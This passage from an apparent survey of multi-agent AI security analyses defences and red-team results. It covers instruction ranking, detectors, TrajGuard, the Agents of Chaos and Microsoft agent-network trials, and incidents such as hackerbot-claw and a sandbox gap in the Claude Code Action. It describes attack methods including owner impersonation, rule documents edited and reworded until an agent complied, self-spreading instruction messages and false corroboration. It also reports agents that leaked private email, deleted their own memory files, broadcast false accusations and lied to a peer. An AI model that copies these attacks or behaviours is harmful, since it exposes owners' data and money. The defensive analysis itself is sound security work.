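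Chen and colleagues found that the search doesn't have to take place on the victim's system. Their attacker developed its attacks on a stand-in, and 18% to 56% of the finished attacks using planted text then worked on other systems, depending on the target. An employee who wanted to defraud the expense system could practise at home on a similar agent and then file a single claim, so the finance department would not see the failed attempts.

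Attackers who have to practise on the real system are easier to catch. If an employee files 99 suspicious claims before one succeeds, the failures can expose the employee, provided that the system records blocked injections and someone reads the records. Laboratory tests rarely include this risk of detection. They allow 200 attempts without penalty, while a company might suspend the account after three. Limiting attempts may be the easiest way to reduce the number in the right-hand column, though it doesn't make the model more robust.

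### Training models to resist

In 2025, researchers found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. The models themselves have improved most since then, largely because developers have trained them against stronger attacks.

One method is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. Developers give it conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that forbids an action and a document that calls for it, and reward it for following the source with more authority. GPT-6 Sol's score of 99.99% is the best current result of this kind. The test measures whether the model follows the ranking when sources conflict, so it provides little evidence about cases where the ranking itself gives the wrong answer.

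The $40 claim is such a case. The payment agent's developers want it to give the orchestrator's requests more authority than text in a form, but the false approval reaches it as part of a request from the orchestrator. A payment agent perfectly trained to rank instructions would therefore pay, and might do so more reliably than a badly trained one. The training can protect the reader agent, which receives the employee's words labeled as a document, but it can't restore that label for the payment agent once the reader agent has removed it.

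The role confusion that Ye and colleagues found is a problem here too. A model may pass a test of ranked instructions partly by recognising the style of an attack, and an attacker can change that style.

Adversarial training tries to address this by continually changing the attacks used in training. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which a program improves by playing repeatedly against an opponent. OpenAI rewarded it for finding attacks that worked. OpenAI then trained its models to resist those attacks, according to 鲍, and also used GPT-Red in the tests.

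This process produced GPT-6 Sol's indirect failure rate of 2.87%. The result is strong, but a model trained against one attacker has an advantage when it is tested against the same attacker. GPT-Red may miss some kinds of attack, and if so, both the training and the test miss them too. A second attacker that uses a different method would make the test fairer. Chen and colleagues' benchmark could in principle provide this, but its published results cover GPT-5.5 and earlier, and its "direct" attacks are requests for harm by a malicious user, a broader category than OpenAI's.

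Both kinds of training can lead a model to mistake legitimate content for an attack. 鲍 reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect warnings and restrictions, the GPT-6 models sometimes mistook the testers' obstacles for prompt injections. These mistakes make the test results harder to interpret, and they are also a practical problem. For example, a payment agent could mistake a genuine notice that a claim is under investigation for an attack, and pay the claim.

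An attack success rate doesn't measure how well an agent does ordinary work. Chen and colleagues report results for both attacks and ordinary tasks, and find little relation between them. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw had the lowest attack success rate for planted text and one of the highest scores for ordinary work, so resisting attacks doesn't have to make an agent less useful. However, their ordinary tasks contain no planted text, so they don't test whether an agent that notices an injection can ignore it and finish the legitimate part of the job.

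Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than single attempts. Opus 4.6 is the clearest example, and newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The evidence since then suggests that training has made single agents much harder to attack, particularly in browsers and in coding. There is less evidence that an agent can safely be given unsupervised access to a bank account.

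### Detectors and marked text

An injection detector is a separate model or program that reads outside text and flags anything that looks like an instruction to the agent. Zhu and Yang describe both a second model that screens what tools return and a classifier trained to recognise instructions. Either can stop flagged text before the agent reads it, which training the agent can't do.

Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4.6 reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, stopping about a quarter of the breaches that would otherwise have happened. This gives some idea of how much protection a layer outside the model can add when the attacker has time. The test measured the safeguards as a package, so it doesn't show how much a detector contributes on its own.

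False alarms are a bigger problem for a detector than for a model, because a detector reads everything. Suppose that one expense form in 1,000 contains a planted line, and that a detector catches 95% of planted lines and wrongly flags 1% of honest forms. Out of 100,000 forms, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 999 honest forms, so more than 90% of its alarms are false. The person who reviews them will soon approve flagged forms by habit, and the detector will then stop few attacks even though it catches 95% of them.

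Testing a detector and a reader agent separately and multiplying their failure rates underestimates how many attacks will succeed. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and the agent obeys 2%, multiplying predicts that one attack in 1,000 will get past both. That would be right only if the two failed independently, but text that seems innocent to one language model often seems innocent to another, and an attacker who knows about both layers will search for text that passes both. An accurate rate comes from attacking the complete system.

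A detector also has to read the employee's form itself, since the reader agent's summary may keep nothing suspicious. (Filters that sit between agents have their own trials.)

Marking untrusted text takes fewer resources because it needs no second model and no retraining. The developer puts boundary markers around anything from outside, or alters its appearance throughout, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Researchers call one family of these methods spotlighting. Marking doesn't block anything, so it raises no alarms. However, it makes the prompt longer, and the model may ignore a legitimate request in the marked text, such as the employee's request to be paid by Friday.

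Marking works only if the model acts on the marks. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the robustness of Claude Code and OpenClaw to defences in the prompt, but they found that sophisticated attacks could still succeed and recommend adding controls outside the model. Ye and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since role labels are a kind of mark. Marking is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it would be unwise to remove any other protection because of it.

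In a multi-agent system, the marks that label text as untrusted also disappear when the reader agent rewrites the text. To preserve them, the system would have to mark the whole summary as untrusted, which would leave the orchestrator nothing it was allowed to act on.

### TrajGuard

Each of these defences mainly checks text. Zhu and Yang (August 2026) built a defence that checks the agent's actions, based on failures that their own automated attacker had found.

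TrajRed's search produces records of runs in which planted text diverted an agent from its task. Zhu and Yang call such a record a trajectory, the sequence of things the agent observed and did. Paying a bill, for example, normally involves fetching the bill, reading the details, verifying the account, starting the transfer and confirming it. An attacked run includes extra steps that lead towards the attacker's account. TrajGuard stores the dangerous patterns. While an agent works, TrajGuard assesses the risk in what the agent has read and compares the run so far with the stored patterns. If they match closely enough, it intervenes before the next tool call takes effect.

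In Zhu and Yang's tests on AgentDojo, TrajGuard cut the success rate of every attack method to near zero. TrajRed's success rate in the messaging tasks fell from 77.1% to 0.0%. Zhu and Yang report that the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before.

Few defences have gone so directly from a test finding to a working check. The approach appeals to companies because every successful attack in testing becomes an example for the guard, so a company that already pays for automated attacks would get a defence from the same spending.

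The 0.0% should be read more sceptically. TrajGuard learned from examples that TrajRed supplied, so TrajRed should be the easiest attacker for it to recognise. Those examples cover only some of the many ways to move money. A more demanding test would run a new TrajRed search with TrajGuard in place and reward TrajRed for reaching the goal by an unfamiliar route.

AgentDojo is also an easy benchmark. Chen and colleagues criticise it because its tools are static and its attacks sit in prepared outputs, so the environment doesn't respond to an agent as a real system would. A guard that compares sequences of actions works more easily when the sequences are short and regular. An agent in a real finance department might take 60 steps over three days, with interruptions, which makes a normal run harder to define. Zhu and Yang's finding that the agents remained useful may not hold in that setting.

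Our $40 claim shows a limit that a better benchmark wouldn't remove. The planted line doesn't add a step or change the account, so the run looks the same as one for an honest taxi receipt. The only thing wrong is that no manager approved the claim, and no action in the trajectory reveals this. TrajGuard would be much more useful against a planted line that tried to send $40,000 to a stranger.

Dividing the expense system's work among three agents makes an attack even harder to detect. TrajGuard monitors one agent's run, which in this system is only part of the process. A guard on the payment agent would see a request from the orchestrator followed by a payment, the same sequence as in every other run.

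## Live trials with persistent agents

An automated attacker finds only the failures its program can check, so live trials, in which people try whatever occurs to them, can reveal others.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a live trial of six persistent agents in February, which they describe in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

### Six agents and their owners

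The agents used OpenClaw and ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, file storage and command-line access, and they could rewrite their own instruction files. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. They shared a server on the chat platform Discord with Chris, who owned Ash. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to Andy, who had a separate Discord server.

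In this study, an agent's owner is the person who sets it up and can change its permissions. Non-owners and other agents could also write to the agent on Discord or by email. The agent's instructions named its owner, but no software confirmed that a message came from that person before the agent acted on it. The agent had to judge the sender's identity from the display name, the tone of the message and, if it checked, the permanent ID of the Discord account.

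OpenClaw advises that its agents are not meant for several users, and that untrusted people shouldn't reach them through channels like Discord. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice, and they gave the agents unrestricted use of their tools. The failures are therefore poor evidence about how a carefully configured personal assistant behaves, but better evidence about what happens when people connect these agents to a group despite the advice.

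### Helping whoever asks

A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to list directories, create and transfer files, and show her what the files contained. She was not their owner, and the requests did nothing to help Andy, who was, but the agents carried out most of them. Those they refused were mainly ones that looked suspicious.

Another non-owner complained that his emails had gone missing, blamed Ash and said he was running out of time. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, with their senders and subjects, and then the text of nine emails from other people.

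The agent Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted an invented owner's personal details. When a non-owner asked for the Social Security number in one of the emails, Jarvis refused. When the same person asked for the emails, Jarvis reacted to the wording of the request rather than the emails' contents and sent them with the Social Security number and bank account details unredacted.

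All these cases lacked a permission check tied to the person asking. Ordinary code could have released the owner's mail only to the owner's account, however urgent the request sounded. A strict rule would also block some help that owners want their agents to give, but the agents' own judgment was no better. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy for one researcher, and revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

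### A false name in a new channel

One non-owner changed their display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. In the channel where Ash had already refused this person, Ash noticed that the account ID had not changed and refused again. The attacker then opened a new private channel. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the attacker administrative access.

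Ash gave great weight to what its owner said. In a separate test, a researcher spent over an hour shaming Ash into promising to leave the server, and a single message from its owner, Chris, reversed this. Owners need that power, but it also gives attackers a reason to impersonate them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions as a partial fix. I think having ordinary code compare the IDs before the agent deletes any file would be safer, because the check wouldn't depend on the model. Neither approach would help if someone stole Chris's account, and other platforms may not offer an ID that is as hard to fake.

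### What passed between agents

Agents also learned from each other. At the researchers' request, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Some of Doug's advice failed because Mira's machine had a different set-up, but they kept exchanging information until a download worked. An agent that accepts another agent's advice this readily may also accept bad advice.

In the clearest example of a bad practice spreading between agents, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to write a set of rules for the server with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first, but he reworded the refused instructions until Ash complied in every case. Ash removed people from the server and sent Flux emails meant to make it shut down. It also shared the link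 with Jarvis without being told to.

Control over stored instructions was the safeguard that mattered here. Ash had saved a link rather than a fixed copy, so the rules could change after it agreed to them. A fixed copy that only Chris could update would have stopped the later edits, but not a harmful rule that was there from the start.

The document reached a second agent, but the case includes no example of Jarvis obeying it, so the evidence of spread is weaker than it may seem.

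After the two weeks, a researcher again posed as Chris and told Ash about an invented emergency involving a dangerous person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but failed only because its account was suspended. A limit on how many people an agent can email at once would have contained the spread by email without requiring anyone to judge whether the accusation was true.

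### Refusals, and what they rested on

Shapira and colleagues also describe attacks that failed.

| What someone tried | What happened | What the refusal rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to broadcast a disguised attack to other agents | It refused every version | The model's judgement of the content |
| Getting Ash to forge an email's sender | It refused, despite several new justifications | The model's judgement |
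| Getting Jarvis to edit stored emails directly | It refused and kept to the normal email interface | The model's judgement, since Jarvis shared storage with the mail server |
| Posing as Chris in a channel Ash already knew | Ash refused | A permanent account ID, which Ash happened to check |
| Emailing Doug and Mira that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts | Both refused | A reply from the Discord account in question |
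| Asking Doug and Mira to move a file | Doug refused and Mira complied | Doug's judgement |

None of these refusals came from a mechanism that would work the same way every time. Checking the account ID came closest, because the ID stays the same when a user changes their display name, but Ash did not do so in the new channel.

The agents Doug and Mira were right to reject the email about Andy, but for a bad reason. They asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy and accepted the answer, though an impostor in control of the account would have said the same. Each agent was also reassured that the other agreed, though both relied on the same account. They rejected every other form of proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have convinced them who he was.

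A model's good judgement is still useful. Without any special defence, the model stopped the broadcast, which would have asked other agents to leak data and spread false information. But the shared rules case shows that one refusal proves little when the attacker can reword the request and try again.

### More than a hundred agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a much larger group, more than 100 agents on an internal company platform. Each agent acted for a person, and the models they ran on ranged from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and voted on each other's posts, and they had been interacting for weeks before the test. The platform's existing guardrails removed low-scoring agents' access to certain tools and made all agents wait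 30 minutes between posts.

In one test, an attacker sent one agent a single message, asking for private data and telling it to pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied, each choosing the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls that the victims' owners would pay for. The agents' limits on actions stopped it without any agent recognising the attack, but only after all six had leaked data.

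All six agents passed the message on, but that isn't enough to show how far it would have travelled across the whole platform. If each agent had only a 61% chance of passing it on, all six would still do so about 5% of the time. The chance of 20 in a row would be about one in 20,000 at that rate, compared with 82% if each agent had a 99% chance. The later laps suggest a high rate for these six agents but provide little evidence about the others.

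The other attacks relied on what agents believed about each other.

- **A false accusation.** The attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. The first agent wrote 108 of the comments. The voting system, which was supposed to protect the platform, made the accusation more visible, and an agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes.
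- **False corroboration.** Three accounts controlled by the attacker contacted agents about an invented audit, and each vouched for the others. One agent named five of its private contacts and summarised their conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. Nothing on the platform checked whether the three accounts were independent.
- **An unwitting go-between.** The attacker gave one agent a friendly pretext for questioning another. It wrote its own, more persuasive questions, and within five messages it had obtained a person's medical schedule, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The victim saw no trace of the attacker, because the messages carried no provenance.

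The go-between did to the attacker's request what the reader agent does to the employee's false approval.

Microsoft Research recommends limiting how far and how fast messages spread, checking that sources are independent, and recording who told what to whom. It does not report testing these measures.

### Agents that warn each other

Some agents on the Microsoft platform became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

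This result is encouraging, but Microsoft Research doesn't report refusal rates from before and after the manifesto, so the agents that quoted it might have refused anyway. A proper test would hide the manifesto from half the agents and run the same attacks on all of them.

In a smaller example from *Agents of Chaos*, Doug and Mira posted summaries of their work in a shared channel after Andy reminded them to deal with their email. Doug saw that Mira had moved a file for a researcher whose similar request Doug had refused, and warned Mira that this looked like a pattern of social engineering. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the policy may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

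Warnings can also be wrong. After Ash wrote on Moltbook about destroying its email set-up to protect a researcher's secret, an agent outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing her password. The researcher had given Ash the password herself and asked it to delete the email. The false accusation on the Microsoft platform spread much as the good advice did, through posts that other agents read and repeated.

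An agent that receives an unverified warning should pause the action rather than punish the accused. If the reader agent warned that a claim looked forged, the payment agent could hold it until a person had checked. A false warning would then only delay an honest employee's claim by a day. An attacker could still use false warnings to block other people's claims, so the company would need to limit how many claims one agent could hold up.

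### Markets run by agents

Agents with different owners also trade with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Some businesses put fake credentials, scare stories or injected instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, injected instructions often sent every payment to the dishonest business.

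Customer agents also had a more basic weakness that businesses could exploit without dishonesty. They chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to take the first offer.

An agent can receive a false statement from a peer that no attacker has compromised. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, with no human involvement once trading began, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody attacked this market, but one agent still told another that it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic attributes to the model playing a human.

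Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market and randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Owners who don't notice that their agent bargains badly may also miss that someone has manipulated it.

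### How often, and why

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 335 sessions and 707 file edits by Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days, but these figures measure the agents' activity, not the number of attacks they faced. Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents fell for the false corroboration but gives no total.

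Controlled simulations can measure how often attacks succeed. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) placed one agent at a time among several users and communities, gave it working memory and files, and ran 208 scenarios that each contained an attack. OpenClaw disclosed protected information in 29% of scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% with Qwen 3.8 Max, but completed the legitimate task in 96% with either model. As in the experiments on dividing work, a company that checked only whether the task was completed would have missed the difference.

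These percentages apply to scenarios designed to cause leaks, not to ordinary office work. The scoring may also inflate them. A trial counts as a violation if either a fixed program or a model acting as judge flags it, so a false alarm from either one is enough.

In a live trial, the cause of a failure is harder to establish than the failure itself. Early in the trial described in *Agents of Chaos*, two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. The team later found that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers deliberately set up a similar exchange, the agents kept it going for about an hour, then stopped on their own.

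The trials also don't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is safer than Kimi K2.5. Ash, which ran on Kimi, suffered the worst failures, while Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, saw through the email about Andy. But the agents also had different owners, histories and attackers, and nobody tried the same series of attacks on both models. Project Deal suggests a way to separate these causes. The researchers could run copies of the same server, assign the models at random and have the same people attack each copy without knowing which model they faced.

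## Incidents and disclosed flaws in deployed systems

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. Unlike the researchers who attacked the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, it did not have permission. Its profile asked for cryptocurrency donations and described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but a person may have directed some of the work.

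### Seven targets

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, documented attacks on seven projects between 21 February and 2 March. The attacker targeted GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that run when someone proposes a change or leaves a comment. Workflows often hold a credential that lets them alter the project. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for these workflows.

Most of the attacks needed no prompt injection. Some workflows ran code from a stranger's proposed change with access to the project's own credential. Others inserted a name the stranger had chosen, such as a file name, into a command without checking it. Both kinds of workflow were confused deputies (programs tricked into misusing their own authority), and a patient human could have exploited them just as well.

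| Project | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Attacker's code ran and stole a credential | Build logs |
| Akri | Attacker's code ran | Build logs |
| Trivy | Attacker took over the whole project | The owner's disclosure |
| Datadog's code scanner | Attacker's code ran | Datadog's own investigation |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Attacker's code probably ran | A delay of over two minutes in a step that normally takes milliseconds |
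| RustPython | The attack started but failed on an error | Build logs |
| Ambient Code's platform | A Claude-based reviewer refused | The reviewer's published comments |

Sharma's post counts at least four successes in the introduction, at least six in a list and five in the closing summary, perhaps because the post grew while the attacks were still going on. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also reports five, but includes RustPython, where the main payload never ran. The best count is four confirmed successes and a fifth that is likely. Sharma rated the Datadog case only as likely, but Datadog later confirmed it.

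The attacker kept trying after failures. At awesome-go it made six attempts over 18 hours, and only the last two worked.

### What limited the damage at Datadog

Datadog sells monitoring software and publishes much of its code. Its account of the attack is *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper.

Datadog already had a language model checking every proposed change for malicious code. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious proposal arrived, but the attacker's command had already run 16 seconds earlier. That command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and within two minutes the attacker had added a commit (a saved change) to the repository. Datadog merged a repair about 11 hours after the first attempt, although Sharma reported that it did so within nine.

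Detection therefore told Datadog what was happening without preventing it. Other controls kept the consequences small:

- Rules covering the whole organisation stopped anyone from changing a project's main branch without a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review.
- Workflows could not create or approve pull requests, even when their credentials otherwise allowed them to write to the project.
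- The attacker could not alter the tags that mark particular versions of the software.
- The workflow held no critical secrets.

The attacker ended up with one harmless commit on a new branch. None of these controls required Datadog to recognise an attack or to know whether it came from a person or an AI.

The attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner owned by Aqua Security, shows what an intruder can do with a more powerful stolen credential. Nineteen minutes after the attacker's code ran, someone used the stolen credential to write directly to the project. The attacker later made the project private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious add-on for a popular code editor. Aqua Security and Datadog both had a vulnerable workflow, but Datadog had limited what an intruder could do with it.

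### The reviewer that refused

At Ambient Code, hackerbot-claw used prompt injection. The project's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and read the project's instruction file before assessing each proposed change. The attacker proposed a change that replaced this file with new instructions, and the workflow loaded the attacker's version. The instructions told the reviewer to edit the project's front page, save the edit and post a false approval. A second attempt presented similar instructions as ordinary project policy.

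The reviewer identified both attempts, refused to comply, and warned the maintainers not to accept the changes. This is more impressive than ignoring a suspicious web page, because the software had presented the file as trusted instructions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents were often easiest to fool through material they treated as part of their own setup.

Sharma concludes that the reviewer's detection was the only defence that held. This overlooks Datadog's controls and a second safeguard at Ambient Code, which Sharma describes elsewhere in the same post. The reviewer's tools let it read proposed changes and post comments but not edit files, so it could not have altered the front page even if it had been fooled. It could still have posted the false approval, because posting comments was its job. The model's judgement was the project's only protection against that, and the damage would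 have depended on whether anyone acted on the comment. The expense system has the same weakness, because the reader agent needs no special permission to report that a manager approved a claim.

Hackerbot-claw also planted instructions in two bug reports at Datadog, where a Claude-based step assigns reports to teams. It tried to make the step relabel every open report and edit the list of people responsible for reviewing code. The planted text addressed some of Datadog's defensive instructions directly, so the attacker seems to have read them. Claude refused both times. As at Ambient Code, a successful injection could have done little, because the step had no access to sensitive secrets and could not change the code.

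Four refusals in four attempts are encouraging, but they are too few to give a good estimate of the failure rate. An agent that obeyed 40% of such attacks would still refuse four in a row about 13% of the time. Combining the four attempts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since the two systems had different instructions and jobs. The attacks were also conspicuous, because they were bug reports that asked for a short story about the person who filed them, which few genuine bug reports do.

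The attacker also gave up on each system after two tries. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. The refusals show that Claude recognised these attacks, but Ambient Code would be unwise to treat them as a reason to let its reviewer edit files.

InfoQ calls this the first documented AI-on-AI attack. That may accurately describe who was involved, but the case is weak evidence about trust between agents. The reviewer read a file in a proposed change from an unknown account and would have read the same file if a person had written it, so the case doesn't test whether an agent places extra trust in another agent it works with.

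### A file reader outside the sandbox

The Ambient Code workflow used Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude inside a project's workflows. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used the action. Researchers at Microsoft found a flaw in how the action protected credentials and demonstrated the flaw in their own laboratory.

Anthropic had anticipated that planted text might make Claude run a command that revealed secrets, so it ran Claude's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the credentials removed. But Claude's tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, where the credentials were still available. Microsoft's planted text got Claude to read them with that tool. Claude then disclosed one of them, a key, in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials did not recognise.

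The agent's file reader could access secrets belonging to the program that ran it. Anthropic had protected the tool that looked dangerous but left a gap in the file reader, which looked harmless. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a fix that stops the file reader from opening certain sensitive system files. The fix closes the route Microsoft found, but it is narrower than moving the file reader into the sandbox because it works only if Anthropic has listed every file that matters.

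An AI model first spent an hour probing the running system from outside and found nothing. Microsoft's researchers then gave a model the source code and directed its work, and together they found the flaw. A company that tests only from outside may miss similar flaws that an attacker with the source code could find.

Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change anything or communicate with the outside. In a multi-agent system, developers should apply this rule to the whole chain of agents. In an expense system where one agent reads untrusted forms without access to the bank account, and another can access the account but never sees the forms, each agent seems to follow the rule, but the system combines all three.

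### Demonstrations with agents that talk to each other

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious agent could do over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A user's financial assistant asked an outside research assistant for market news. A2A lets agents exchange several messages about one task, so the research assistant was able to start a longer conversation before answering.

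In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, tools and earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant's extra requests led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The researchers could follow the exchange on a developer's screen, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the market news.

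Unit 42 found no flaw to patch in A2A itself and had not seen criminals use this attack. The failure was in the financial assistant, which let an agent used to supply news influence what the assistant disclosed and bought. Unit 42 suggests asking the user to confirm important actions through a channel the model can't influence, checking that each message still fits the original request, verifying the other agent's identity, and showing the user what the agents are doing.

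Unit 42 reports no tests of these measures. Requiring the user's confirmation would probably have stopped the share purchase. The leak is harder to prevent, because few developers would ask the user to approve every answer to a clarifying question. Verifying the research assistant's identity would not have helped if its legitimate owner was the attacker or if someone had compromised it.

Unit 42 also argues that a malicious agent is more dangerous than a malicious document because the agent can adapt over several messages. This is plausible, but two demonstrations can't establish it. To test it, the researchers would have to put the same requests in a document and compare the results over many trials.

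Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* examines Amazon Bedrock, a service that companies use to build teams of agents. The attacker was a legitimate user typing into a chatbot, and none of the agents was malicious. The researchers used one of Amazon's sample applications, in which a supervisor agent directed three specialist agents that gave advice on energy use and solar panels. They kept the default instructions and switched off Bedrock's protections.

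They first worked out how the application routed requests and what each specialist did. They then got the supervisor to forward their text unchanged to the specialist they had chosen. The specialists revealed the substance of their instructions and details of their tools. One also filed a support ticket that falsely reported a hardware failure and requested a refund of 20,000. The refund had only been requested, so in a real company the loss would depend on whether the next person or program to handle the ticket checked the story.

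The supervisor was supposed to decide which requests a specialist should receive, but it failed as a boundary because it just passed requests along. Its instructions forbade it to disclose information about the other agents, but the researchers got around this by asking indirectly. Amazon didn't need to change Bedrock, because its existing guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all the demonstrated attacks once the researchers turned it on.

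That result is good evidence that companies should turn the guardrail on. It shows less about how well the guardrail resists a determined attacker, because the researchers developed their attacks with it off and do not report redesigning them to get past it.

### From one protocol to another

In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed the same kind of flaw in servers that connect agents to tools. Each server accepted a web address or similar destination from an agent and contacted it without checking where it led. Someone who could steer the agent could therefore make the server contact systems inside the organisation's network.

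The account comes largely from Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported the flaws. Google's case is better documented. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's toolbox did not safely control redirects from one address to another. Google's fix checks destinations against lists of allowed and blocked addresses. Mohiuddin says that at JPMorgan, one tool already checked addresses but a similar tool beside it did not.

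The idea that such a flaw could spread between agents comes from the same researcher's earlier work. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June draft for an internet standards body, calls the pattern "protocol pivoting". A planted instruction makes an agent use an MCP tool against an internal system. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and may deal with an outside service on the first agent's behalf.

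The draft describes this sequence but doesn't demonstrate it, and lists it for further analysis. The researcher's scanner looks for flaws in individual MCP servers, and the draft reports tests only on servers built for that purpose. The October repairs make the first step more credible because real servers had the flaw, but they don't show that an instruction crossed from one agent to another in a deployed system.

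### What criminals have done

Criminals have attacked the software around agents, often without using prompt injection. Mittwald, a German web host, offered a connector that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker found a flaw in the connector, stole the session tokens that kept customers logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing in its logs.

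The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a December campaign in which criminals published fake connectors for cryptocurrency exchanges. The victims' mistake was installing the connector. The malware started before the agent made its first tool call, so an agent that resisted every injection would not have protected them.

Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection. Microsoft's researchers found real attempts in public GitHub projects. In one case, a planted request led an AI bot to propose a change to a documentation site, adding code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The bot was a functioning agent, but the project was a copy of the real one. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to practise, but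 doesn't know whether they meant to exploit the weakness or report it.

### How common injection attempts are

The best figures for the public web come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Researchers confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,600 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly one page in 125,000. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would open an affected page about every four months. The injections were concentrated on just 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

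However, agents don't choose pages at random. The figure also does not cover email, private documents or expense forms, which attackers can use instead of public pages. For example, an employee trying to get $40 with a false approval will put it where the reader agent is certain to find it.

Most of the suspected prompt injections that researchers find on the web are not serious attacks. Google searched Common Crawl, leaving social media for a separate study, and found that most initial matches were harmless, often research papers or articles explaining prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the false matches. What remained included pranks, attempts to influence search results, messages telling AI agents to stay away and some malicious attacks. One kind of planted text was meant to delete all the files on a user's computer. Google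 judged even that attack unlikely to succeed and attributed most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

In describing the same research, AI News (2026) claimed that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents. Google had counted only text on pages, not the agents that read the text, obeyed it or caused a loss. Each of those numbers would be smaller than the one before.

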